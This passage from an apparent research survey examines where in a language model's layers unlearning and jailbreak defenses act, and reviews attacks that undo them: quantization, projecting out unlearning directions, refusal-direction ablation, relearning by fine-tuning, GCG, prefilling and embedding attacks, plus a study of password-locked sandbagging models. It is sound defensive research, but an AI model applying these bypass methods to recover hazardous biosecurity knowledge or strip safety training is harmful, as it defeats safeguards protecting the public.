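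FOM-UL's memorization score also rose under quantization, from 1.24 to 2.04 at 8 bits and 2.44 at 4 bits, but stayed well below the original model's 5.80. Ranjan and colleagues argue that concentrating the training on a few layers makes each change larger and so more likely to survive quantization. They found that 5.6% of the weights FOM-UL updated had changed enough to survive 4-bit rounding, compared with 0.7% for a method that trains the whole model. They didn't measure this separately for early and late layers. When they wrapped the questions in jailbreak prompts, the FOM-UL model gave the forgotten answer 11.6% of the time, up from 8.7% with plain prompts.

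Fang and colleagues tested KUDA with a prompt attack that emphasizes key words in the question. They compared models trained on Harry Potter books and BBC news with models that had never seen those texts. Under attack, the RMU models answered more questions about the removed material than the comparison models did, while the KUDA models answered fewer. The KUDA models also showed no clear recovery of the removed material after 8-bit or 4-bit quantization.

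## Experiments that vary the layer in jailbreak defenses

Huu-Tien and colleagues compared layers for unlearning by training a separate model at each of 29 layers, and they published the scores. The experiments on jailbreak defenses are much smaller. The two clearest layer comparisons use text classifiers instead of chat models and show their results only in charts. The most detailed work on text-generating models shows where noise breaks refusals, but it doesn't compare defenses trained at different layers.

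### Where to add the noise

Sheshadri and colleagues list the choice of layers among the settings that influenced their results with targeted LAT, but they give no scores for alternatives to the four evenly spaced layers they used. The size of the advantage over a single layer is therefore unknown, and part of it may arise because four layers allow more noise in total.

Casper and colleagues varied the layer they perturbed in untargeted latent adversarial training (LAT). They trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer classifier, to detect descriptions of people being injured. They averaged three runs per layer and scored each classifier on ordinary text and on misleading examples written by people. Perturbing most of the early layers worked fairly well, and layer 3 worked best.

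In this sweep, the noise at each layer was limited to a fixed proportion of that layer's activation norm, so differences in norm between layers did not distort the comparison.

However, the choice of layer may not have mattered much for this task. Even at layer 3, LAT improved the overall tradeoff between ordinary and adversarial performance by only 1.1% more than noise at the embeddings did. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, Casper and colleagues chose a layer near the output rather than an early one, and there LAT's improvement was 68% greater than that of ordinary adversarial training.

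He and colleagues later tuned LAT on language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. An attack succeeds if it makes the model misclassify a review that it had classified correctly. The best layers were again early:

| Model | Best layer to perturb | GCG success, no defense | GCG success, LAT | GCG success, embedding-space training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 4 | 97% | 2% | 8% |
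| Qwen-2.5-3B (36 layers) | 8 | 99% | 10% | 35% |
| Pythia-1.4B (24 layers) | 4 | 97% | 14% | 19% |

He and colleagues tuned the layer and the noise limit together and reported only the best combination, so the scores don't show how much worse other layers were. The last two columns also differ in which weights were trained, as well as in where the noise was added. LAT trained all the weights, while embedding-space training used small adapters on a model compressed to 4-bit weights.

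These results favor a single early layer for classifiers, while Sheshadri and colleagues favor several layers for chat models. The findings are compatible because neither group published a comparison of one early layer with four spread-out layers under the same total noise limit.

### Moving a small edit

LAT-ReFT, the less compute-intensive defense that He and colleagues propose, allows a cleaner comparison of layers because its small edit to the hidden states has the same number of trainable weights at every layer. In several of the unlearning sweeps, by contrast, moving the loss deeper also added trained layers.

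One experiment tested the edit at an early, a middle and a late layer of Pythia-1.4B, always covering the last 20 tokens of the review. GCG succeeded much more often against the late edit than against the other two. Random token strings succeeded less often than GCG, but they also worked best against the late edit. Accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed high with all three edits.

Testing three placements gives enough evidence to advise against editing at the end of the model, but not enough to identify the best layer. In the finished Pythia classifiers, the edit is at layer 12 of 24 for film reviews and spam, but at layer 18 for a task that involves checking passwords, so an edit three-quarters of the way through the model is not always too late.

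Late edits may fail because the edit is too small to remove a disturbance that has already spread. A related experiment shows how much its capacity matters. On Llama-3.1-8B, with the other settings fixed, they varied the number of directions the edit could change:

| Directions | GCG success |
|---|---|
| 4 | 94% |
| 16 | 87% |
| 32 | 56% |
| 64 | 15% |

A late edit might also work if it could change more directions, but He and colleagues did not report testing this. If it did work, the weakness of late layers would be due to the small size of the edits, and designers could infer little from it about LAT or circuit breakers, which train many more weights.

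He and colleagues take results from a training shortcut as further support for early and middle layers. To save computation, they generate the adversarial noise on a copy of the model that lacks a quarter of its feed-forward neurons. When they kept the neurons with the largest product of activation and gradient, most of which were in early and middle layers, GCG succeeded against the resulting defense 33% of the time, compared with 26% when they used the full model. When they removed neurons at random, GCG succeeded 95% of the time. These results show that their score identifies useful neurons, but they are only indirect evidence about depth. A fair test of depth would remove equally important neurons from early and late layers.

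The attacks in all these tests were also fairly weak. GCG could use gradients that passed through the edit, but it ran for only 10 rounds and added only 10 tokens. He and colleagues did not test attacks that exploit knowledge of the edited layer or positions, which they leave to future work.

### Position in the text

Each hidden state belongs to a token position as well as a layer. A 24-layer model reading 500 tokens computes 12,000 hidden states, and an edit to the last token at layer 12 directly changes only one of them. Attention can still carry a disturbance from unedited positions to the last token, as the theorems on LAT-ReFT describe, and choosing a better layer does not prevent this.

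He and colleagues kept the edit at layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B and varied how many tokens it covered. GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the edit covered only the last token and 26% when it covered the last 20, enough to include the whole attack. Accuracy on unaltered reviews did not change. However, part of the improvement may come from the training noise. The method adds noise at the same positions it edits, so the version that edited only the last token also trained against a narrower attack.

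They then moved the attacker's 10 tokens to other places in the review:

| Place of the added tokens | GCG success, no defense | GCG success, LAT-ReFT |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 26% | 24% |
| 90% of the way through | 58% | 34% |
| End | 97% | 26% |

The classifier computes its answer from the last token, so tokens at the end influence it most directly and are the most dangerous without a defense. The edit removes most of that advantage. It helps less against tokens placed 90% of the way through, which come before the last 20 positions in reviews of more than about 200 tokens, and it makes almost no difference against tokens at the beginning.

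A chat model generates its answer one token at a time, each at a new position, so there is no single last token to protect. In the LAT experiments on jailbreaks, the noise covered only the request, while prefilling attacks act on the start of the answer. Prefilling was still the most successful attack on the defended Llama-3-8B, possibly because the answer positions had no noise. But it was also by far the most successful attack on the original model, so this is weak evidence. Adding noise to the answer positions at the same four layers would test this explanation directly.

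The kind of attack used in training can matter more than depth or position. In the password task, the prompts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so 10 added tokens are a large change. GCG succeeded 88% of the time against full LAT and 52% against LAT-ReFT, both of which train on noise in the hidden states. It succeeded only 4% of the time against R2D2, a defense that trains on actual GCG attacks.

### Finding and training the weak layers

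Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, took a different approach. They measured how easily noise at each layer makes a model comply with harmful requests, then trained the model to resist that noise. They began with a random vector $\delta$ and rescaled it to match the hidden state $h$:

$$\delta' = \mu(h) + \frac{\delta - \mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}\,\sigma(h)$$

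Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a vector's entries. Each time the model generated a token, they added $\delta'$ to the hidden state at one layer. Because the noise scales with the state, early and late layers receive noise of the same relative size.

The noise is as long as the state, because the two vectors have the same number of entries, mean and standard deviation, although Gu and colleagues describe these perturbations as small. If the state's entries average close to zero, the noise is also nearly at right angles to the state, so adding it turns the state by about 45 degrees. A layer can therefore fail this test without being sensitive to subtle changes.

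Gu and colleagues added noise at each layer of 12 models and tested 100 harmful requests per layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the noise succeeded on 41% of requests at the most vulnerable layer and on 96% of requests at one or more layers. The 96% figure allows 32 attempts at each request, and each extra attempt is another chance for a grading error, since the language model that graded the answers agreed with human labels only 79% of the time. When Gu and colleagues used gradients to choose the direction of the noise, success at the most vulnerable layer rose to 82%.

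Adding noise at every step made the model's predictions drift further from normal as the answer got longer, whichever layer received the noise. A layer's apparent weakness therefore depends partly on how many tokens the experimenter lets the model generate.

The defense, Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT), trains the model on a collection of successful attacks. For each one, it adds random noise at the layer where the attack succeeded and trains the model to give its original safe answer anyway. After only 20 training steps, Gu and colleagues average the new weights with the original ones, giving the new weights as large a share as they can without lowering accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a reasoning test, by more than five points.

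| Model | Weakest layer, before and after | Noise success at that layer, before and after | Share of new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 17, then 16 | 33%, then 20% | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9, then 7 | 60%, then 28% | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 27, then 14 | 44%, then 25% | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14, then 19 | 36%, then 13% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 23, then 15 | 40%, then 20% | 0.2 |
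| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17, then 14 | 35%, then 30% | 0.1 |

The Llama-3.1-8B models have 32 layers and the others have 28. Across the models, the weakest layer ranges from about a third of the way up the network to the last layer, so the results don't show a depth that designers should always protect. Before training, the layers on either side of the weakest one were just as weak in both Llama-3.1-8B models. The exact layer is also uncertain because the results depend on the random noise. With three random seeds, the success rate at the weakest layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 42%, 56% and 65%.

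LAPT lowered the peak attack success rate (the highest at any layer) in every model, so the training did not simply move the full weakness to another layer. But the results can't show whether protection spreads to untrained layers, because the training examples came from attacks on many layers. A proper test would leave attacks on some layers out of the training data and then add noise at those layers.

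The results also don't show that targeting the weak layers helps, because Gu and colleagues did not train a comparison model with the same amount of noise at randomly chosen layers. LAPT's loss is computed at the model's output, so training can also change weights far from the layer with the noise. Differences in the share of new weights also complicate comparisons between models, since the two models with the largest share improved most and the one with the smallest share improved least.

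On harmful requests without added noise, the gains varied widely. Training reduced Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's compliance on the HEx-PHI test set from 62.8% to 15.7%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's compliance on another test set, AdvBench, fell only from 45.5% to 44.5%. That starting rate is suspiciously high, because Gu and colleagues describe the same model's compliance without an attack as extremely low on other AdvBench requests. They tested LAPT with random noise and plain requests, so their results don't show how well it resists prompts optimized to break it.

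### Circuit breakers and layers chosen by a classifier

Zou and colleagues did not vary the layers in their ablations of circuit breakers, but they did test the same layers, 10 and 20, on a second task. They added examples of harmful function calls, the commands that AI agents use to operate software, and trained Llama-3-8B with the same hyperparameters as before. Compliance with requests for harmful actions fell by 83% to 84% relative to the baselines, even when the attacker forced the model to begin its answer with a function call. These layers therefore worked for both tasks, but others might have worked equally well.

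*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) proposes choosing layers with a classifier instead of a sweep. At each layer, a classifier labels prompts as jailbreak or benign based on the hidden states. The method skips the layers where this works best during inference, on the assumption that they are the most susceptible to jailbreaks. The paper applies it to a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its safety mechanisms removed.

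A classifier can work well at a layer that does not help the jailbreak succeed, because the outputs of earlier layers stay in the residual stream. A classifier at layer 20, for example, may be detecting information that layer 8 added. Skipping layer 20 would remove only that layer's own output and leave layer 8's in place. Researchers could test whether the classifier is a good guide to which layers to skip by comparing the effect of skipping the layers it selects with the effect of skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers.

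### A controlled comparison

An experiment that isolates the effect of layer choice would train many versions of one defense on the same chat model, with the same data and number of steps. For circuit breakers on a model with 32 layers, three sets of runs would separate the choices that earlier studies changed together:

| Question | Keep the same | Vary |
|---|---|---|
| How deep should the loss be? | Adapters in layers 0 to 5 | One loss, at layer 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 31 |
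| Which weights should change? | One loss, at layer 20 | Adapters in layers 0 to 6, 7 to 13 or 14 to 20 |
| Do more loss layers help? | Adapters in layers 0 to 20 and the total weight of the loss | Loss at 20 alone, at 10 and 20, or at 5, 10, 15 and 20 |

For LAT, the equivalent test would compare noise of length $\epsilon$ at one layer with noise of length $\epsilon/2$ at each of four layers. The squared lengths add up to the same total in both cases, since $4(\epsilon/2)^2 = \epsilon^2$. The experimenter would measure each length relative to the hidden states at that layer.

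Researchers would need to tune the strength of the loss or noise separately at each layer, because a single setting can favor a particular depth, as RMU's fixed target length did. The fairest comparison would use versions that lose the same amount of ordinary ability and refuse the same share of harmless requests.

Researchers should then test every version on both a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and attacks designed around its own layers, with equal computation for each attack. If a defense applies its loss at layer 10, for example, the attacker could search for a prompt that produces a harmful answer while keeping the states at that layer close to those of the original model. Against LAT, the attacker could add noise at the layers where training added none.

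Training all 12 versions of circuit breakers with three random seeds each would take about 12 hours on one GPU, based on the 20 minutes per run that Zou and colleagues report. The attacks would take much longer, since the unsuccessful GCG search against RMU alone ran for over seven hours. They would also need many requests, because with 100 requests per version and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

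The most useful result would show whether the same layers work best against both fixed prompts and the tailored attacks. If the rankings differ, tuning on fixed prompts, as Zou and colleagues did, could favor layers where an informed attacker can easily bypass the defense.

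## Measurements inside defended and unlearned models

Besides comparing models' scores in layer sweeps, researchers can compare a trained model's hidden states with those of the original to see what the training changed and at which layers. This helps distinguish two ways an attacker can get a forbidden answer out of a model. The attacker can cancel the change, returning the hidden states to roughly their original values. The attacker can also bypass it, so that the answer reaches the output through other layers or token positions while the states at the loss layer stay disrupted.

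Covering more layers might stop attackers who go around an edit. It may not stop attackers who reverse the edit, because the same weakness could appear at any layer. Against them, the designer would do better to make the edit harder to cancel.

### Where circuit breakers change the states

Zou and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B with and without circuit breakers on replies prefilled with the first words of harmful instructions. At each token, they measured the cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states and the norm of each state. At layer 5, the states hardly differed. From layer 10 upward, the cosine similarity dropped sharply within the prefilled words, before the model had generated any of its own. The norms often grew much larger too, although the loss on harmful text does not control them. Mistral-7B gave similar results.

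The change therefore begins after layer 5 and no later than layer 10, the lower of the two loss layers. Zou and colleagues expected little change before layer 10, but their setup did not guarantee it, because the adapters in layers 0 to 5 were trainable and received gradients from both losses. Training apparently left those layers' effect on harmful text almost unchanged and altered layers closer to the loss instead. In practice, the edit may involve fewer layers than the 21 that were trained.

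These plots can't show whether later layers could still use the original information. Cosine similarity is the very quantity that the loss reduces, so a drop at layers 10 and 20 confirms that training worked on these prompts but does not show that anything was erased. Suppose the adapters leave the original state $h$ in place and add a vector at right angles to it, $r$ times as long. The cosine similarity between the old and new states is then

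$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

For $r = 10$, the similarity is about 0.1 and the new state is about ten times as long as the old one. A plot would show a low cosine and a large norm, as the plots for circuit breakers often do. The new state would still contain all of $h$, but after normalization a later layer would receive it at a tenth of its usual strength. A state that had lost $h$ completely could produce the same plot.

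The effect also varied between prompts. On a request about explosives, the states at layer 20 grew much longer, but those at layer 10 did not. On Mistral-7B, a disguised spelling of a drug's name delayed the effect. The cosines fell only slightly, and the states in later layers grew longer only after the model had begun to write. Zou and colleagues call this a common pattern under attack, in which the model starts a harmful answer but switches to meaningless text before producing anything useful.

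Such a delay would let attention pick up information from token positions that the defense did not change, as described earlier. The published plots cover a handful of prompts that triggered the defense, so they don't show what the hidden states look like when an attack succeeds.

A later experiment gives some evidence that circuit breakers leave the underlying ability intact. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password, then added circuit breakers. With the password, accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of its ceiling. Removing the circuit-breaker adapter restored the password-locked model.

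The second result was almost certain in advance because the adapter holds every change from training. The first is more informative because the model could still answer with the adapter active. However, training had disrupted only the states that occur without the password, so the test shows that the ability survives when the defense does not trigger. It doesn't show that the ability could get past a defense that has triggered.

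### Refusal after latent adversarial training

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examines how models trained with latent adversarial training (LAT), which contain no injected vector, represent refusal. It compares three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with noise at the embeddings, and one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4, the layer Casper and colleagues chose.

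For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, they took the difference between the hidden states and measured how much of its variation lay along a few directions:

| Version | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 5% |
| Embedding-space training | 44% | 5% |
| LAT at layer 4 | 54% | 20% |

The noise concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over many. They removed each model's own refusal direction from every layer and sent it 520 harmful requests. The LAT model still refused 16.9% of them, compared with 20.4% for the original and 38.1% for the model trained with noise at the embeddings. The gap between LAT and the original is within the margin of error, but the embedding-space model was clearly more robust. The LAT model's refusal direction was also the most effective against all three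 models.

When Abbas and colleagues repeated the attack one layer at a time, removing refusal worked best at layer 14 in every version of the model. Training with noise at layer 4 had not moved this weak point, so an attacker doesn't need to know which layer LAT perturbed. The LAT model did give unusually many invalid responses when the attack targeted layers 2 to 4. The noise at layer 4 may explain part of this, but Abbas and colleagues could not explain the result at layers 2 and 3.

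This result comes from a single model trained with the untargeted version of LAT. The targeted version, which Sheshadri and colleagues built to defend against jailbreaks, perturbs four layers and the embeddings, and may affect refusal differently.

### RMU's jump at layer 8

RMU changes a model's internal states much more visibly. The informal 2024 study that described the method as flooding the residual stream with "junk" compared Zephyr-7B with the RMU version that Li and colleagues had released. Two researchers did the study in only a few days, examining the last token of a handful of hazardous prompts. The two models' states were similar until the start of layer 8, where they suddenly diverged and the norm of the RMU model's states jumped.

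The disturbance appears at the start of layer 8, as expected, because that is the output of layer 7, where RMU computes its loss. RMU trains layers 5, 6 and 7, so the disturbance could have built up over all three, but the sudden jump suggests that layer 7 adds most of it.

The researchers estimated the direction of the junk by averaging the difference between the two models' hidden states on hazardous prompts, separately for biology and cybersecurity. They then prevented the RMU model from writing to those directions. Its hidden states again resembled the original model's in direction and length, and it wrote coherent sentences again. It also recovered about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on the WMDP biosecurity questions and 45% on the cybersecurity questions. Based on the scores Li and colleagues published, its biosecurity accuracy would be roughly 54%.

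With the junk removed, the RMU model's answers were coherent but not always correct. When asked to name a mutation that makes a flu virus resistant to a drug, the original model gave one, and the RMU model produced little but line breaks. After the junk was removed, the RMU model answered in fluent English but wrongly said that no such mutation was known.

The researchers therefore distinguish a shallow effect of RMU from a deeper one. The shallow effect is the junk, which anyone with access to the hidden states can remove. The deeper effect is whatever keeps the remaining knowledge inaccessible once the junk is gone.

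Their explanation for the deeper effect concerns individual neurons in the feed-forward networks. The output of such a network is a weighted sum,

$$\text{output}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

where $a_i(h)$ is how strongly neuron $i$ fires and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the vector it adds to the stream. RMU's training code changes the vectors $\mathbf{w}_i$ but not the weights that determine when a neuron fires. Neurons that fire on hazardous text are the natural ones to carry the junk, and they may also have been the ones that helped to answer hazardous questions. If training bends their output toward the junk direction, their old contribution is lost.

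If training only changed $\mathbf{w}_i$ to $\mathbf{w}_i + k_i\mathbf{u}$, projecting out $\mathbf{u}$ would leave almost all of $\mathbf{w}_i$ and restore nearly everything. To repurpose $\mathbf{w}_i$, training must also shrink or change its other parts. The researchers ran preliminary tests of this idea, but the results were inconclusive.

A simpler explanation is also possible. The direction they removed is an average over prompts, so if the disturbance varies with the text, removing the average leaves the rest in place. Some of the "deeper" effect would then be leftover disturbance.

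One of RMU's authors replied that the paper's threat model assumes the developer keeps the weights and applies unlearning last, and welcomed tests against a wider range of attackers. This is a fair reply for closed models, since a user who can only send prompts can't project anything out of the hidden states. The author also wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning at all, or whether "circuit breaking" would describe it better. A later comment pointed out that the paper had already acknowledged RMU's weakness against attackers with access to the weights and included an experiment on it.

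### Six models with the same knowledge removed

An informal study from 2026 repeated this test on a different model with more methods. It used six existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made to unlearn the WMDP biosecurity material by a different method. Two used RMU, one of them with ILU, an addition meant to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning. The other four used losses on the model's output: NPO with and without ILU, GradDiff, and IDK-AP, which trains the model to say it doesn't know.

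The study first tested whether the models were merely refusing to answer. It could isolate a clean refusal direction in only one of them, RMU with ILU. Removing that direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but biosecurity accuracy did not rise, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. In that model at least, unlearning and refusal are separate mechanisms.

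Two other interventions did restore accuracy. One removed the average difference between the original and unlearned models' states on hazardous text, as in the 2024 study. The other trained the unlearned model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The original model scored 73.2% on the biosecurity questions.

| Method | Biosecurity after unlearning | After removing the direction | After training on math | MMLU before and after training on math |
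|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 69.5% | 62.5% to 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 57.8% | 65.3% to 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 49.3% | 54.6% to 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | No confirmed recovery | 44.3% | 54.7% to 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 40.4% | 47.3% to 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | No confirmed recovery | 54.1% | 24.9% to 54.7% |

Removing random directions, or a control direction built in the same way, did not produce a comparable gain. For RMU, removing the right direction recovered 57% of the lost accuracy, compared with 71% on Zephyr-7B. Two of the four methods that train on the output showed no confirmed recovery, and IDK-AP showed little. This difference fits RMU's use of a single fixed target, which gives its edit an obvious direction to remove. NPO is an apparent exception, but its higher score is hard to interpret because the model wrote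 incoherent text whatever the prompt.

Training the RMU model on math problems recovered about 92% of the lost accuracy, far more than removing the direction did. Most of the knowledge that was still inaccessible after the direction was removed must therefore have remained in the weights. If RMU did repurpose some neurons, the rest of the model could apparently work without their original contribution. GradDiff's gain is weaker evidence that knowledge survived, because its MMLU score also rose from chance level to 54.7%, so the training probably repaired the model in general.

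Multiple-choice scores probably overstate all these gains. In the study, the two RMU models explained the answers that became correct once the direction was removed, and only 40% to 47% of the explanations supported the answer. The rest contradicted it, were incoherent, or were unrelated to it. Even among answers that were correct both before and after the removal, only 60% to 63% had a supporting explanation, so some of the confusion comes from the unlearned models. These checks used small samples.

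### LUNAR and the one-direction edit

LUNAR (LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection) makes an even narrower edit than RMU. It retrains only the output matrix of one feed-forward network, so that questions about the forgotten material lead to internal states in which the model says it lacks the information. Its developers reported that it resisted several attacks that use the model's internals. Another informal study from 2026 applied LUNAR at layer 22 of Llama-2-7B to make the model forget facts from a set of invented legal contracts, then tried to recover those facts.

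The change to the matrix turned out to be almost rank one, which means that a single pair of vectors describes nearly all of it:

$$\Delta W \approx s\,\mathbf{a}\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}$$

For an input $x$, the edit adds $s(\mathbf{b}\cdot x)\,\mathbf{a}$ to the layer's output. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ determines when the edit takes effect, and the added term always lies along $\mathbf{a}$. Projecting out $\mathbf{a}$ therefore removes the whole edit, along with only the small part of the model's normal output that lay in that direction. When the researcher did this, accuracy on the forgotten facts returned to 100%.

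That test used the original weights to find the direction. The researcher also tried without them, comparing the unlearned model's states on questions it declined with its states on questions it answered. Layer 22 stood out from the other 31, which revealed where the edit was. The direction found there had a cosine similarity of 0.988 with the true one, and using it brought accuracy to 45%. Moving the edit to another layer would probably not help much, since the same comparison covers every layer.

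The study also used a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers that overlapped enough with the correct ones. Before this training, the model gave an unlearned fact about 5% of the time in a single attempt and about 30% of the time when allowed 16 attempts. After five passes through the data, the single-attempt rate was 60%. Most of the weight changes were in layers below 22, and the training had not undone LUNAR's matrix.

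The researcher concludes that training led the model to bypass the edit. This is the most direct evidence of a bypass in any of these studies, but a smaller change could also explain it. The edit takes effect only when its input points along $\mathbf{b}$. Small changes in earlier layers could turn that input away from $\mathbf{b}$, so that the edit never switches on and the answer passes through layer 22 along its usual path. Measuring $\mathbf{b}\cdot x$ before and after training would show whether this happened. Since the reward depended on correct answers, the model may also have relearned some of the facts.

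The forgotten facts were synthetic and the edit covered only one layer. The researcher suggests that redirecting states at several layers might be much harder to defeat.

### Testing whether later layers can use a state

The cosine and norm comparisons do not show what a later layer can do with an altered state. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests this directly by putting a hidden state from an unlearned model into the original model at the same layer and letting the original model's remaining layers finish the computation. If the answer becomes much less likely, the state has lost the information; otherwise, the information is still there in a usable form.

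To set the scale, they did the same with a comparison model that had never seen the forgotten facts. At each layer $l$, the share of the knowledge that unlearning had erased is

$$\text{erased}_l = \frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{never taught}}}$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. Here $\Delta_l$ is the average drop in the log-probability of the answer's tokens. The overall score is a weighted average over layers, in which layers with a larger $\Delta_l^{\text{never taught}}$ count for more. Lee and colleagues applied it to 150 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the invented authors from TOFU.

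The following figures come from one of their examples, in which a model trained to prefer "I don't know" should have forgotten that an author writes historical fiction:

| Layer (of 0 to 15) | Drop with the never-taught model's state | Drop with the unlearned model's state | Erased, by this test | Erased, by the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | -0.059 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
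| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The logit lens detected none of the fact from layer 7 to layer 13, but the original model could still extract most of it from the same states. Unlearning had changed the form of the information so that the output matrix could no longer decode it directly, although the layers in between could. A low cosine similarity in a circuit-broken model could be misleading in the same way.

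The second column also shows that the original model could compensate for a bad state at an early layer. At layer 7, even a state from a model that had never learned the fact lowered the probability of each answer token by only about 5%, compared with about 82% at the last layer. The layers after layer 7 supplied the missing information, either by reading earlier token positions, which the test leaves unchanged, or by retrieving the fact themselves. The grafting experiment by Kim and colleagues could not test whether a model that knows a fact can compensate in this way. Because the original model did so in this example, an early edit at one token position looks easy to bypass.

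RMU and circuit breakers are harder to bypass this way because they disturb the states at many positions of a harmful text. The delayed response to the disguised drug name shows that they don't always do so from the start.

Lee and colleagues trained 18 RMU models, applying the loss at layer 5, 10 or 15. The RMU model that did best on the usual tests scored 0.67 on their scale, where 1 means that the knowledge is as absent as in a model that was never taught it. A threshold of 0.77 best separated models that had seen the facts from those that hadn't, so this model counts as retaining some of the knowledge. Their ranking includes only the best version of each method and does not compare the three loss layers.

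The test uses the original model's later layers, which might decode an unlearned model's states better than that model's own later layers can. This matters less for RMU, because the layers above the loss layer keep their original weights.

### Reversed or bypassed

The evidence on relearning points mostly to reversal. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, recorded the outputs of the feed-forward networks in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found the directions along which those outputs vary most on the forget set. They then tracked each direction $\mathbf{v}_k$ through unlearning and relearning:

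$$\text{Recovery}_k = \frac{\langle \mathbf{h}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{relearned}},\, \mathbf{v}_k\rangle}{\langle \mathbf{h}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{original}},\, \mathbf{v}_k\rangle}$$

A value of 1 means that relearning returned the output to its original position along that direction. Unlearning had mainly changed the output along a few dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along minor directions. The pattern was similar for every unlearning loss tested, including RMU's.

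They explain this with a simplified model of training in which recovery along a direction with variance $\sigma_k^2$ after $T$ steps is about $1 - e^{-c\sigma_k^2 T}$, for some constant $c$. If relearning had reversed 90% of the change in a dominant direction, it would have reversed only about 2% of the change in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

The recovery test retrained each model on 80% of the forgotten facts and measured accuracy on the other 20%, chosen to share as little information as possible with the rest. RMU had lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 64.0% to 26.7%, and retraining raised it to 49.8%. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 28.7% with RMU and rose to 54.6% after retraining. RMU had also lowered MMLU from 65.1% to 45.5% in the biosecurity run and to 52.8% in the cybersecurity run, so some of the gain may come from repairing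 general ability, as with GradDiff.

If edits are weak because they are concentrated in the dominant directions, an edit that avoids those directions should last longer. Xiao and colleagues removed those directions from the loss. This barely helped RMU on either set of questions, but it worked better when combined with a filter on the weight updates. In a version with a different loss and the same filter, cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when they removed the 32 most dominant directions, compared with 36.9% for 32 middle-ranked directions and 37.6% for 32 random ones. Which directions an edit uses therefore matters, though it is not the whole explanation. They averaged their measurements of the directions over all layers, so the results don't show whether some layers are easier to restore than others.

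For RMU, the best-supported account is that recovery mostly reverses the edit. Projecting out one direction returned the hidden states to near their original values, which would not happen if the model had reached the answer by bypassing a state that was still disrupted. Recovery also reversed LUNAR's edit at the layer where it was made. Only the reinforcement learning result suggests that the model bypassed the edit, and the edit may instead have failed to activate in that case.

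Canceling an edit restores an answer only if the rest of the model can produce it. In RMU, the 24 layers above the loss layer and the 5 below the trained ones keep their original weights. These layers did not recover the answer from the damaged state, but they could use the state once someone had repaired it. To prevent this, a designer would have to change what those layers can do. Moving the same one-direction edit to another layer would not achieve that.

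The question remains open for circuit breakers. Their loss has no fixed target, so there may be no single direction to remove, and the published measurements show the defense working rather than failing.

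## Adaptive attacks on jailbreak defenses

The hidden-state measurements published with circuit breakers cover prompts that the defense blocked. Other researchers have since found many attacks that it does not block, including two that succeeded on every request in their tests. Most of these attacks search for any input that produces a harmful answer, and the researchers recorded only how often the attacks worked. A high success rate therefore shows that the defense has a weakness, but not that the weakness comes from the choice of layers.

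### The original attack on hidden states

Zou and colleagues ran their steering attack on layers −20 to −11, counting back from the last. In a model with layers 0 to 31, layer $-n$ is layer $32 - n$, so the range is

$$32 - 20 = 12 \quad\text{to}\quad 32 - 11 = 21$$

The adapters cover layers 0 to 20, which include nine of the ten steered layers. Anything the attack adds after layers 12 to 19 passes through at least one trained layer, which can respond to it. Additions after layers 20 and 21 pass through no trained layers.

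The test did not include steering at layers 22 to 31, so the attack's low success rate is no evidence about those layers. Testing them would require the undefended model as a comparison, because steering so close to the output may have little effect in any model.

### Stronger searches

Another attack in the original tests optimizes the numerical embeddings of the input instead of choosing real words. It succeeded 9.6% of the time on the defended Llama-3-8B and 15.7% on the defended Mistral-7B. Zou and colleagues call it unrealistically strong, since ordinary users can't enter such inputs.

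Schwinn and Geisler repeated the attack in 2024 with better optimization and a different starting point, which raised the success rates to 51.7% and 57.2%. When they also generated several answers per attack, the rate reached 100% on both models. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) treats this result as part of the standard that new representation-level defenses have to meet.

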